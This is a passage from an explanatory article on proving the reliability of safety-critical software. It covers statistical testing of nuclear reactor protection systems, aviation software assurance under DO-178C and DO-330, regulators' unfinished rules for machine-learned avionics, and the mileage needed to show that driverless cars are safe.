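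P(p ≤ q | n passes) = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ⁺¹

This is the earlier formula with one extra test. It takes 4,602 passes to reach 99% confidence that the failure probability is below 1 in 1,000, the figure Bishop and colleagues quote. The prior still matters despite this close agreement, and a uniform prior is an odd belief to hold about a reactor protection system. It gives even odds that the system fails on more than half of all demands, and only a 0.1% chance that it meets the target. Assessors who object to this prior can use conservative Bayesian inference, which requires them to state only a few beliefs they are willing to defend.

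Now suppose that the system fails once in n demands. With the same prior, the chance that it is worse than the target becomes

P(p > q | one failure in n) = (1 − q)ⁿ⁺¹ + (n + 1) q (1 − q)ⁿ

If the system fails once in 5,000 demands, confidence that its failure probability is no worse than 1 in 1,000 falls from 99.3% to 96.0%. Reaching 99% would then take about 6,600 demands in total, with no further failures.

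In a nuclear safety case, a single test failure defeats the claim, even though the claim could still be fairly well supported statistically. Software that fails on one sequence of inputs will fail whenever that sequence recurs, and nobody would knowingly leave such a fault in place. The developers correct the software, and the testers start again from zero because the corrected program is a different program. The testers also need new demands, because passing the old ones may show only that the developers fixed what they had seen.

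Restarting the tests after each failure raises the chance that an inadequate version will eventually pass, and the formula does not account for this. Suppose developers produce ten versions in turn, each with a true failure probability of 1 in 1,000 per demand. Any one version has a 1% chance of passing 4,603 demands, but the chance that at least one of the ten passes is almost 10%. An assessor should therefore ask how many earlier runs ended in failure, and whether the corrections gave good reason to think that the last version was better.

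### What the arithmetic assumes

The formula applies only if the test demands match real use, the trials are independent, failures can be detected reliably, and the software stays the same. IEC 61508 lists the first three conditions and also requires more than 100 tests with no failures.

**Realistic demands.** Bishop and Povyakalo explain that testers must identify the events that could require a trip, such as a loss of coolant, a pump failure or a control rod failure. They must then estimate how often each event occurs and work out how it would affect temperature, pressure, coolant flow and neutron flux. Their 2016 example with five classes of demand showed that underestimating a frequency can badly weaken the bound. Rare events are the hardest to estimate. In the same paper, they consider an event that engineers expect in one demand in a million but that could account for one in 10,000.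 That error could make the bound about 100 times worse. Testers can guard against such errors by running at least five tests of every rare event. With 50 such events, this adds at most 250 tests to the 4,600, and it protects the bound as long as no single rare event exceeds about 0.1% of real demands.

**Independent trials.** Because operators normally reset a protection system after each trip, testers can reproduce its starting state by resetting it between tests. They can also run thousands of demands in quick succession, provided the time since the last reset doesn't affect the response. A slow-developing fault, such as a counter that overflows after three months, would violate this condition. The tests would miss it because each demand comes moments after a reset, while the real system might run for a year before its first demand.

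*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that when an assessor doubts that tests are independent, a longer run of passes can, for some systems, eventually lower the assessor's most cautious estimate of confidence. The long run may mean only that the tests resemble one another, in which case the later ones added little evidence. This eventual drop cannot happen if the assessor thinks the software might have no faults at all, which is plausible for a sufficiently simple protection system. In the paper's reactor example, the assessor starts out 70% confident that the software has no faults.

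**The calculation assumes that every failure is noticed.** A reactor protection system has an unusually simple test oracle, because every simulated plant fault should lead to a trip, though the oracle must also check that the trip came in time. If it misses half of all failures, 4,603 passes support a failure probability of only 1 in 500, and if it can never detect some kind of failure, no number of passes can rule that kind out. Because a trip is always the correct response in these tests, a broken system that trips all the time would pass them all, so spurious trips need separate tests in which the correct response is to do nothing.

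Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, use invented numbers to illustrate how much a weak oracle can reduce the value of passed tests as evidence. In their example, a correct system passes its tests 98.5% of the time, but an incorrect one also passes 33% of the time, so a pass has a likelihood ratio of only about 3. If the developers first have to show that the specification is clear enough to test against, the oracle improves and the ratio rises to about 7.5.

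**Unchanged software.** The result applies to the version that the testers ran. At Sizewell B that was the final version, although earlier, in 1990, engineers were testing a prototype whose hardware would not go into the reactor (Hansard, 1990). Someone must also check that the installed program is the one that the analysts and testers examined. Ward cites a 1992 paper by two Nuclear Electric engineers, Pavey and Winsborrow, on demonstrating that source code matches the contents of the memory chips.

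### Later tests in British nuclear plants

Engineers have since used statistical testing on nuclear equipment that informs operators rather than shutting the reactor down. Gough and Kuball (2014), in *Application of Statistical Testing to the Data Processing and Control System*, report the method's successful use at Dungeness B, where EDF Energy was replacing an obsolete computer system. The University of Bristol's *Statistical testing validates new protection software for nuclear power stations* describes the old equipment as an alarm system for the operators.

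Kuball, who leads this work at EDF, gives more detail on several smaller devices in *Black Box Testing for Functional Safety* (2024). In one case, EDF needed to replace the controller of a valve that relieves steam pressure. The testers generated random but realistic pressure changes from a computer model of the plant. To judge whether the new controller responded correctly, they compared it with both a model controller and the obsolete one. The tests exposed a configuration error, which the engineers corrected before the device passed.

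Another case involved two devices in sequence, a detector for rapid changes in strain and a unit that raises the alarm. The detector failed to respond to some changes just beyond its limit. It had an undocumented feature that rounded a time setting down to the nearest five seconds. The engineers changed the configuration and ran a new set of tests without failures. The alarm unit took longer than expected to respond and to restart after a power loss. EDF consulted the manufacturer, accepted this behaviour and added it to the operating instructions.

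That decision may have been reasonable, but it affects what "no failures" means. The formula takes the oracle's pass and fail results as fact. If people decide whether a result counts as a failure after seeing it, the confidence figure depends partly on their judgement. Defining failure in writing before the tests would reduce this problem.

The profile can also be a matter of judgement. When EDF tested motor-protection relays, it weighted the four functions under test equally in every operating condition, which looks more like a convention than a measured frequency. But the target failure probability was only 1 in 100, so a few thousand tests would support it even if the profile were considerably wrong.

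### Hinkley Point C and tests of components

The plan for Hinkley Point C, a nuclear power station under construction in the west of England, is more ambitious. The University of Bristol quotes EDF's 2017 proposal to run 50,000 tests on the final software release at 99% confidence. If the software passed them all, the formula above would support a failure probability of about 1 in 10,900, close to the target that the experts abandoned at Sizewell B. At one minute per test, one test rig would need about five weeks.

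Tests passed by the first software version do not count towards the 50,000, although testing it can reveal faults to fix in the second. *Inspection of factory acceptance testing of the protection system* (2021), from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), records that tests of the first version were for "debugging" only and that no safety claims for the application software rested on them. In March 2024, functional testing of that version was under way in Erlangen, Germany, and the second version was effectively the one to be delivered to the site (ONR, 2024).

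At both Sizewell B and Hinkley Point C, the hardware for only one component of the system was available for long test runs. This raises the question of what tests of the parts can show about the whole. Bishop and Povyakalo answer it in three steps. They identify each minimal set of components whose joint failure would defeat the system, add up the passed tests within each set, and take the smallest total, N_min. The bound on the system's failure probability is then

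ln(1/α) / N_min

The analysis assumes the worst case, in which the components in the least-tested set all fail on exactly the same demands, rather than assuming that components fail independently. The table applies this assumption to 3,000 passed tests, at 95% confidence, on a system with three channels, at least two of which must work.

| Software in the three channels | Tests per channel | N_min | Bound |
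|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 1,000, 1,000, 1,000 | 3,000 | 0.0010 |
| Identical | 100, 100, 2,800 | 3,000 | 0.0010 |
| Different | 1,000, 1,000, 1,000 | 2,000 | 0.0015 |
| Different | 100, 100, 2,800 | 200 | 0.0150 |

If all three channels run identical software, testers can use any one of them, because all three would fail on the same inputs. If the channels run different software, the bound gets worse, because a test of one program is not a test of another and two programs might still share a fault, for example if both teams followed the same faulty specification. Engineers usually vary the software so that one fault will not disable every channel, and the worse bound does not mean that this makes the system less reliable.

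If the failure of any single component defeats the system, the failure probability that passed tests can support depends on how many tests the least-tested component has passed. EDF's strain detector and alarm unit were linked in this way. EDF could not run large numbers of tests on the two together, so it ran about 3,000 on each. By Bishop and Povyakalo's method, 3,000 passes on each would support a failure probability of about 1 in 1,000 for the whole chain at 95% confidence, ten times better than the 1 in 100 that EDF needed. But the calculation requires realistic inputs to both devices, and the testers had simplified the strain signals on expert advice.

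### Two legs and how far they add up

British regulators ask for two kinds of evidence about important safety software. The first, "production excellence", is evidence that the developers followed the relevant nuclear standards, with extra measures to compensate for any weaknesses. The second, "independent confidence building", is a separate examination of the finished product. Bishop and colleagues quote the regulator's principles, which call for a team independent of the suppliers to check the final software, preferably by different methods, and for an independent assessment of the test programme.

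Statistical tests belong mainly to the second leg. In Kuball's account of EDF's approach, that leg also includes static analysis, commissioning tests and records of prior use, and the plant's operator or its agent does the work with the particular application in mind. The first leg concerns whether the developers worked in a way that tends to prevent faults, while the second concerns whether this product, in this plant, appears to have any. The University of Bristol, in an account of its own research, reports a case where examining the product separately was useful, because statistical tests of a turret control system found every fault that standard testing had found and some that it had missed.

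To combine the confidence from two legs, Bloomfield and Rushby picture all the ways a claim could be false as a region, weighted by probability, and each leg as removing part of it. If the legs are independent, the combined doubt is the product of the doubts each leg leaves. In their example, an assessor is 95% confident in a claim from testing and 90% confident from static analysis, which leaves doubts of 5% and 10%. The combined doubt is 0.5%, so the combined confidence is 99.5%.

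Without independence, the combined confidence from two legs can vary widely. Bloomfield and Rushby consider two legs that each give 49% confidence. Together they give 49% if both remove the same doubts, 74% if they are independent, and 98% if they remove entirely different doubts. Which case applies cannot be determined from the two individual figures.

A mistake shared between legs limits total confidence, however strong each leg is. Suppose there is a 2% chance that the specification sets the trip limit too high. If developers and testers both rely on the specification, the tests will miss the error, as with the engineer who misread the pump's requirement. Confidence in the protection system then cannot exceed 98%. A different team might remove this risk by deriving the limit afresh from the physics of the reactor, but not by using the same document.

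Bloomfield and Rushby account for such doubts by multiplying the combined figure by the assessor's confidence that the legs are adequate and independent. If that confidence is 90%, the 99.5% in their example becomes 89.5%, which is lower than the 95% from testing alone. An assessor who applied the rule mechanically could therefore raise the score by discarding the static analysis. Their formula for completely overlapping legs never gives less than the stronger leg, here 95%, which is a more sensible minimum when independence is in doubt.

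### Can a number describe confidence in a whole case?

Calculations for a whole plant need a single failure probability for each system, and people may be tempted to supply one by claiming less than the evidence seems to support. Bishop and colleagues describe this reasoning at one stage of the Sizewell discussions. People were reasonably confident of 1 in 10,000, so they would claim only 1 in 1,000 and treat that as certain.

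Bishop and colleagues test this with a worst-case calculation. Suppose an expert has a doubt x that the failure probability is below y, and says nothing more. The worst possibility consistent with this is that the system fails with probability y if the expert is right, and always fails if the expert is wrong. The chance of failure on the next demand is then at most

x + y − xy

An expert who is 99% confident that the failure probability is 1 in 100,000 can therefore support a claim of only about 1 in 100, because in the worst case the remaining 1% of doubt is about a system that always fails. To justify 1 in 1,000 from a belief in 1 in 10,000, the expert would need to be about 99.91% confident. Failure-free tests help greatly because they rule out this worst case, since a system that always fails would have failed on the first demand. With a uniform prior and 5,000 passes, the expected chance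 of failure on the next demand is about 1 in 5,000.

This calculation concerns one claim about one system, but other researchers have tried to calculate confidence in an entire assurance case, from the evidence up to the top claim. Graydon and Holloway examined twelve such methods for NASA in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016). Five used Bayesian networks, which link probabilities that depend on one another, six used theories that score belief and uncertainty separately, and one used weighted averages. Graydon and Holloway reproduced the published examples where they could, then altered them to see whether the results still made sense.

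Graydon and Holloway found implausible results for nine of the twelve. They could not test the other three, because two came without a worked example that could be replicated and the third's example did not lend itself to a fair variation. One of the nine had been applied to a safety case covering 21 hazards. When Graydon and Holloway replaced good evidence about one hazard with strongly unfavourable evidence, the score for overall safety fell only from 0.80 to 0.77. They then described 19 of the well-controlled hazards as a single hazard, without changing the system or what was known about it, and the score fell to 0.08.

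Another method calculated confidence in safety by combining confidence that known hazards were under control with confidence that the list of hazards was complete. Reducing confidence in the list from 99.9% to 0.1% lowered confidence in safety only from 90% to 86%, which is implausibly high for someone with almost no confidence that the list is complete.

Graydon and Holloway argue that anyone who proposes a method for deciding whether to put a critical system into service must show that it works in practice, and they found very little evidence of this. The evidence for one method was an experiment with 31 master's students, and for another it was a survey of 21 safety experts. They do not conclude that the underlying probability theory is wrong. They suggest better tests, which would check whether different assessors reach similar results from the same argument, whether different sound arguments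 for the same system receive similar scores, and, where records exist, whether systems with higher scores have fewer accidents.

Bloomfield and Rushby's report, published in December 2025, is partly a reply. It also replaces their own earlier method, which multiplied confidence or added up doubts at every step. That made the top claim's score very low in almost any large case, whatever the quality of the argument, and they no longer recommend it for general use. The new method chooses a formula according to how the lower claims support the upper one:

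- Where different kinds of evidence support the same claim, the doubts multiply.
- Where each claim covers a separate part of the risk, the result is an average weighted by risk.
- Where each claim depends on the one before, the confidences multiply, each assessed on the assumption that the earlier claims are true.

Their main answer to Graydon and Holloway is that nobody should calculate a score until reviewers have dealt with the defeaters and judged the argument logically sound. A case with strongly unfavourable evidence about one hazard would fail that review, so a high average could never hide it. The nearly worthless hazard list would fail too. For less extreme values, their formula responds more sensibly than the one Graydon and Holloway criticised. With 90% confidence that the known hazards are under control, it gives 89.9% if the list is 99.9% certain to be complete and 76.5% if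 it is 85% certain.

This handles the extreme examples well but moderate ones less well. Suppose reviewers accept all 20 claims about equally serious hazards, with 95% confidence in 19 of them and 60% in the last. The average is still 93%. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that their averages are not very sensitive to one weak claim, but reply that assessors would see the low figure beside that claim and investigate. If so, the overall score adds little to the individual figures.

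Bloomfield and Rushby also discuss the objection that the result depends on how finely an author divides the claims. Two equally weighted claims at 95% and 50% average 72.5%, but if the author splits the first into ten claims at 95% each, the average becomes 90.9%. They call the example contrived, because each smaller claim would have less evidence and so deserve less confidence. Their weighted formula addresses the objection more directly, because the result remains 72.5% if the ten new claims share the weight of the old one. However, somebody still has to choose and defend the weights.

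The disagreement is partly about what the numbers are for. Graydon and Holloway ask whether a score can justify putting a system into service. Bloomfield and Rushby more modestly propose using it, after a logical review that remains the main assessment, to compare arguments, find weak points and decide where more evidence is worth gathering. They support this use with derivations and worked examples, but no trial in which independent assessors apply the method to real cases. Until someone runs such a trial, the 99% from 5,000 passed demands is much better supported than a 99% attached to a whole safety case, because engineers can check its assumptions one by one.

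## Airliner software: claims too strong for testing to reach

The calculation at Sizewell B was practical because the target, one failure in 1,000 demands, was modest by the standards of commercial aviation. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) classes a failure as catastrophic if it would cause multiple deaths, normally with the loss of the aircraft. The FAA requires such a failure to be "extremely improbable", which its *System Design and Analysis* (2024) defines as not expected to occur during the operating life of all aircraft of a type. This means a probability on the order of one in a billion (10⁻⁹) per flight hour, or less.

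This failure rate is less extreme than it sounds. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a system with this rate would still have about a 10% chance of failing at least once across a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. They also note that the guidance of the time left software faults out of the figure, but they argue that a figure based on risk analysis has to cover every cause of failure, including design mistakes.

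### Billions of hours

For software that runs continuously, the formula for failure-free tests uses hours in place of demands. A system with failure rate q survives t hours with probability e^(−qt), so confidence of 1 − α requires ln(1/α)/q hours without a failure. With q = 10⁻⁹ per hour, that is about 3 billion hours at 95% confidence and 4.6 billion at 99%. One test rig would need about 342,000 years to run 3 billion hours, and 1,000 rigs would need 342 years. Littlewood and Strigini's 10% figure implies that the fleet in their example would fly about 100 million hours in 30 years. Even if it flew them all without a failure, the record would support only an upper bound of 3 × 10⁻⁸ failures per hour at 95% confidence, which is 30 times too high.

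In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA engineers Butler and Finelli consider a stricter target, a 10⁻⁹ probability of failure during a ten-hour flight. A system that only just met it would run for an average of 10 billion hours before failing. Even testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years to produce one expected failure, and the equipment is so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies. Running the tests faster than real time works only for systems that receive inputs infrequently. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing would be enough. But a flight-control computer receives ten or more inputs a second, and its designers usually use most of its computing power, so the tests can't run much faster than real time.

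Computers have since become much faster and cheaper. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), a retrospective on their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini accept that engineers can now run very extensive tests on emulators, which are programs that imitate the aircraft's computer. If an emulator ran 100 times faster than the real equipment, about 3,400 of them could complete 3 billion hours in a year. But Littlewood and Strigini argue that other doubts then matter more, such as whether the test equipment and the oracle can be trusted.

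### What a clean record predicts

Littlewood and Strigini prefer a Bayesian version of the calculation, which gives the chance that a system will survive some further period. Suppose an assessor knows nothing about the failure rate λ and treats every value as equally likely. After t₀ hours without a failure, Bayes' rule gives λ the probability density t₀e^(−λt₀). Averaging the survival probability e^(−λt) over this density gives

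P(no failure in the next t hours) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, the result is one half, so a system that has run for t hours without failing has only even odds of running for another t hours. After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of completing the next ten-hour flight without one is 99%, but the chance of running for another billion hours is about one in a million.

An assessor who starts with a stronger belief can reach a stronger conclusion, but the belief then does most of the work. Littlewood and Strigini describe prior beliefs with a gamma distribution, which has two parameters, a and b. The formula becomes

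P(no failure in the next t hours) = ((b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t))ᵃ

If a is 1, the median time to failure is b + t₀. Suppose the assessor wants a median of a million hours but can test for only 1,000 hours. Then b must be 999,000, so the assessor must believe almost the entire claim before the first test.

Littlewood and Strigini look for other evidence that could justify such a belief, and find each kind too weak. One kind is the development method's track record. If a method has succeeded on all n of its past projects, an assessor who began with no opinion should give the next project an (n + 1)/(n + 2) chance of success. That is 92% after ten successes, and in practice nobody has shown that the ten earlier products met such a strict target.

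Debugging also has diminishing returns, because it tends to find the faults that cause frequent failures first. In tests of one command and control system, the mean time to failure was 289 units at the 40th failure, and the total testing time was 22 times that. By the 130th failure, the mean had risen to 1,054 units, and the total testing time was 70 times that. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

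A mathematical proof can cover every input, but it applies to a formal description of the software and its surroundings, which may not match the real aircraft. The proof may also contain errors. By 2011, Littlewood and Strigini thought the tools for such proofs had improved, but they complained that nobody collected data on how often a "proved" property turns out to be false.

An assessor can combine these sources by using the confidence gained from the development method as the prior for the tests. The result is better than either alone, but Littlewood and Strigini do not expect a dramatic improvement, and the gap to 10⁻⁹ is several orders of magnitude.

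### Why redundancy does not rescue the calculation

Hardware engineers reach very low failure probabilities by using several components that are unlikely to break at the same time. Butler and Finelli examine the same idea for software. Three teams write separate versions of a program from one specification, and a voting mechanism takes the majority answer. Suppose each version fails with probability p = 10⁻⁶ per execution. If the versions fail independently, the chance of at least two failing together is about 3p², or 3 × 10⁻¹². At one execution per second, the system would fail about once in 100 million hours, and testers would need to measure only the much higher failure probability of each version. Without independence, the probability of failure in an hour could be anywhere from zero to about 1%.

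The result therefore depends on how often two versions fail on the same input. The system fails whenever that happens, so its failure probability can't be lower than the probability that any given pair fails together. To claim 10⁻⁹ for the system, someone has to show that each pair fails together no more often than that. Butler and Finelli see no realistic way to show this except by testing for as long as it would take to test the whole system.

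A shorter test could easily mislead. In one of their examples, each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and independence would imply a system failure rate of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. If the true rate of joint failures were 10⁻⁷ per hour, a century of continuous testing would have a 92% chance of revealing none. A team that took that result as proof of independence would understate the system's failure rate by a factor of more than 300.

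Experiments with separately written programs have found far more joint failures than there would be if the programs failed independently. Littlewood and Strigini accept that using several versions generally makes a system more reliable. It is hard to show how much more reliable, though, because experiments can measure joint failures only in programs that fail fairly often.

### What DO-178C requires instead

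The FAA accepts that exhaustive testing of complex systems may be impossible or impractical. Manufacturers may instead use development assurance, a disciplined process for reducing errors in requirements, design and implementation, with more rigour where a failure would do more harm. For software, the usual guideline is DO-178C. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) describes it as an acceptable way to comply with the regulations, but not the only one. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) takes the same position in its counterpart document, *AMC 20-115D* (2017).

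Under DO-178C, software has a level from A to E that depends on the worst failure it could contribute to. Level A is for catastrophic failures. The levels have no associated failure rates. The committee behind an earlier edition considered numerical requirements for software errors but concluded that the available methods could not give sufficiently trustworthy results.

Testers derive their test cases and expected results from the requirements, and include abnormal inputs as well as normal ones. Developers also maintain traceability in both directions, so they can follow each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, and each piece of code back to a requirement.

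While the tests run, a tool records which code they exercise. If some code never ran, the team has to find out why. A test or a requirement may be missing, or the code may serve no purpose. Coverage in DO-178C is therefore a check on the tests and requirements, not a reason to write tests from the code. If an engineer wrote a test just to run a missed line and copied the expected result from the program's output, coverage would rise but the team would not learn whether the line was correct.

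At Level C, the tests must run every statement. At Level B, they must also make every decision come out both true and false. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which requires the tests to show that each condition within a decision can change the outcome by itself. Hayhurst and Veerhusen report in *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* that many developers in an industry survey considered this requirement difficult and its cost exorbitant.

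### A small example of MC/DC

After landing, an airliner raises panels called spoilers on its wings to reduce lift. Suppose they should deploy only if the pilot has armed them and the aircraft is on the ground. The software treats the aircraft as on the ground if there is weight on the wheels or the wheels are spinning:

deploy = (weight on wheels OR wheels spinning) AND armed

| Test | Weight on wheels | Wheels spinning | Armed | Deploy |
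|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | false | true | true |
| 2 | false | false | true | false |
| 3 | false | true | true | true |
| 4 | true | false | false | false |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the weight on the wheels, and the outcome changes, so that condition can affect the decision by itself. Tests 2 and 3 show the same for the spinning wheels, and tests 1 and 4 for arming. These four of the eight possible combinations achieve full MC/DC. A decision with ten conditions typically needs about 11 tests, compared with 1,024 for every combination. Tests 1 and 4 alone would make the decision come out both true and false, but neither covers spinning wheels without weight on them.

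Suppose the programmer forgets the wheel-spin condition and writes "deploy = weight on wheels AND armed". Test 3 would expose the fault, but the coverage tool measures the code as written, which has only two conditions. Tests 1, 2 and 4 achieve full MC/DC on the faulty program, and all three pass. The team will run test 3 only if a tester derives it from the requirement. If the requirement also omits wheel spin, nobody has a reason to write the code or the test for it.

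Tests that achieve full coverage can also miss a wrong number. If "wheels spinning" means a wheel speed above 70 knots and the programmer types 7, tests at 0 and 150 knots will pass. On Ariane 5, the conversion that overflowed did not depend on any decision, and any ordinary test of the alignment function could have run it without exceeding the limit.

The layout of the code also affects which tests satisfy MC/DC. Suppose the programmer calculates "on the ground" on one line and "deploy" on the next. The tests could then achieve full MC/DC even if they tried spinning wheels only with the spoilers unarmed, when the output is false whatever the first line calculates. *The Effect of Program and Model Structure on the Effectiveness of MC/DC* (2014) examines how much such differences affect the value of MC/DC.

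Full MC/DC means that the tests exercised every decision and that each condition affected its decision's outcome at least once. This makes unintended logic in the program harder to miss.

### Probable freedom from faults

None of this evidence measures a failure rate. Because good practice aims to avoid and remove faults, Littlewood and Strigini suggest in their 2011 article that it is better interpreted as evidence for a "probability of perfection", the chance that the software has no faults that could cause the failure in question.

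A claim that software has no relevant faults has an advantage over a claim that its failure rate is very low, because it does not weaken as the fleet flies more hours. If an assessor is 90% confident that the software has no such faults, the chance that it never causes a catastrophic failure is at least 90%, however many aircraft use it and for however long. A system known to fail at a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour also has about a 90% chance of running without failure for the 100 million hours in Littlewood and Strigini's example. The two claims are therefore equally reassuring over the life of that fleet, and the life of the fleet is the period used in the FAA's definition of "extremely improbable".

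A 90% chance that the software has no faults is less reassuring on the first flight than a failure rate that meets the target of 10⁻⁹ per hour. Suppose the remaining 10% is the chance of a fault that causes a failure once in 10,000 hours. The overall chance of failure in the first hour is then 10% of 10⁻⁴, or 10⁻⁵, which is 10,000 times the target. Testing and early operation reduce this risk, because a fault that causes failures so often would probably show up within a few tens of thousands of hours.

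Let p₀ be the initial confidence that the software has no relevant faults, and let λ be its failure rate if it does have some. After t₀ hours without a failure, the chance of a failure in the next t hours is

(1 − p₀) e^(−λt₀) (1 − e^(−λt)) / (p₀ + (1 − p₀) e^(−λt₀))

The assessor does not know λ, but can look for the value that makes this chance largest. That value lies between the extremes, because software with a very high λ would already have failed, and software with a very low λ would probably survive the next period too. The table compares this worst case with the result for an assessor who starts from ignorance.

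| Length of the next period | Chance of failure, starting from ignorance | Highest chance of failure, starting 90% confident of no faults |
|---|---|---|
| The same as the record so far | 50% | 2.6% |
| 10 times as long | 91% | 7.3% |
| 100 times as long | 99% | 9.5% |

Operating experience therefore provides much more assurance when added to this kind of confidence than when starting from ignorance. Airlines also receive a new type of aircraft gradually, so the fleet does not normally go from a few test flights to millions of hours at once. Each period without a failure is evidence that the next, somewhat longer period will also be free of failures.

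### Objections to the argument

The weakest point is the initial 90% confidence. Littlewood and Strigini find little hard evidence of how much the recommended practices improve the chances of success. Under their formula, a method that had produced eight products, all fault-free, would justify 90% confidence that the next one is fault-free, and 98 such products would justify 99%. The long service of existing airliners is relevant evidence, but a product that has not failed may still contain faults. The record also applies only to the extent that the new software resembles the old, and Littlewood and Strigini know of no convincing way to measure that resemblance.

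After a software update, the old version's record remains useful only if the developers can show that the change doesn't affect the functions that matter. The relevant faults also include errors in the requirements, which tests derived from those requirements are poorly suited to find.

Some engineers reject failure probabilities for design faults altogether, considering them unachievable and a temptation to self-deception. Others have used Littlewood and Strigini's own result to defend the existing approach, arguing that if nobody can demonstrate a rate of 10⁻⁹, DO-178B (the edition before DO-178C) was right not to ask for a demonstration. Littlewood and Strigini disagree. They had summarised the approach in 1993 as requiring a very low failure probability and then accepting "some other, insufficient method of certification". The difficulty of demonstrating the rate is not evidence that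 following the guideline achieves it.

They would rather have regulators state how much confidence the evidence supports, even if the answer is uncomfortable. Regulators could then openly set a less strict requirement for a system's early years, as a decision about acceptable risk. Designers could also rely less on complex software, as at Sizewell B, which has a simpler secondary system. This seems a stronger position than treating compliance with DO-178C as proof of a 10⁻⁹ failure rate, though the standard may still be the best available way to make faults unlikely.

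### When a tool's output may go unchecked

Confidence in the software also depends on the tools that developers use to write and verify it. A companion document, DO-330, sets out how to qualify a tool, which means gathering enough evidence that it works to rely on its output. Rapita Systems, which sells verification tools, explains that a tool needs qualification if developers use it to meet a DO-178C objective without verifying its output. The decision has five steps:

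1. The team asks whether the tool replaces, reduces or automates an activity that DO-178C requires. An ordinary text editor does not, so it needs no qualification.
2. If the tool does, the team asks whether someone will verify its output by the usual means. A compiler usually escapes qualification in this way, because testers run the compiled program.
3. If nobody will, the team works out what harm an error in the tool could do.
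4. The type of harm and the software's level together determine a tool qualification level, from TQL-1 (the strictest) to TQL-5.
5. The team meets the objectives that DO-330 sets for that level.

| What an error in the tool could do | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a fault into the aircraft's software | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Miss a fault, when the team has used the tool's result to justify dropping some other activity | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
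| Miss a fault, with no such reduction elsewhere | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

A code generator belongs in the top row and a coverage analyser in the bottom row. A static analyser belongs in the middle row if, for example, the team uses its results to justify skipping some tests.

A tool that can insert a fault is more dangerous than one that can only miss a fault, because it can spoil correct software, while the other does harm only if somebody has already made a mistake. Suppose a code generator introduces a fault into 1% of modules. A checking tool that misses 1% of faults, in a program where 5% of modules have a fault, lets one through in only 0.05% of modules. The middle row is stricter than the bottom one at Levels A and B because the team has given up another chance to find what the tool missed.

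AdaCore's *DO-330/ED-215 tool qualification document* explains that DO-330 is based on DO-178, so qualifying a tool at TQL-1, the strictest level, resembles developing Level A software. For TQL-5, the team mainly has to define what it needs the tool to do and show that the tool does it in its intended setting.

### Machine-learned software and AI tools in late 2026

DO-178C fits machine-learned software poorly. Nobody can trace an individual number inside a neural network to a requirement, because training derives the numbers from data. Structural coverage also becomes much less informative. The program that runs a network mostly multiplies and adds, with few decisions, so a handful of inputs could achieve full MC/DC regardless of what the network has learned. The FAA's *Technical Discipline* page on machine learning states that assuring the safety of such systems "cannot rely on traditional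 aviation design assurance".

In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, partly in response to the European Union's AI Act, but the rules are not yet final. EASA (2026) told a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities that a model's behaviour is inseparable from the data and the learning process that produced it. Developers would therefore need evidence that their data are representative, and that the model generalises to new inputs and is robust within a declared range of operating conditions. These requirements resemble the conditions for statistical testing more than the objectives of DO-178C.

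The proposal covers systems that assist people or work with them. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that it applies to supervised and unsupervised learning, and leaves generative AI and reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) for later. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, as of September 2026 EASA had not yet responded to the public comments or issued a planned second proposal, which would adapt the rules to individual areas of aviation. In June, EASA (2026) released a draft guidance paper that adds reinforcement learning and operations with no human user present.

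The industry standard for machine learning is also unfinished. SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE are writing it under the names ARP6983 and ED-324. In August 2025, they were aiming to publish it in June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025). EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists it as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026.

In the United States, the FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* sets out a plan to work within existing requirements where possible. It separates AI that stays fixed after training from AI that continues to learn in service. This matters for test evidence because a system that keeps learning may no longer be the one that passed the tests. A June 2026 transport report, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, still describes uncertainty about how to certify such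 systems with confidence.

EASA's position in September 2026 on AI tools used on the ground followed the same principle as DO-330. A tool might not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on the output in safety-related work without such verification, they should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. An AI model that drafts flight software could therefore be used without qualification if engineers verify its code as thoroughly as a colleague's, but a model whose review replaces an engineer's would need qualification. EASA's conference paper does not explain what would count as independent verification if an AI model also wrote the tests.

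## Driverless cars: from miles driven to a claim about crashes

Companies already run driverless cars on public roads, using the kind of machine-learned software that aviation regulators are still working out how to approve. The safety claim is usually that the cars crash less often than human drivers would over the same miles. Injuries are common enough for a large fleet to test such a claim within a few years, but deaths are much rarer.

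### How many miles are enough

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the American research organisation RAND, calculates how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they were at least as safe as people. There were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles on American roads in 2013. If each mile counts as a separate trial, the formula for failure-free tests gives about 3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or 275 million miles without a death, at 95% confidence. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to drive that far. Google's fleet had 55 cars at the time and had driven 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode since 2009.

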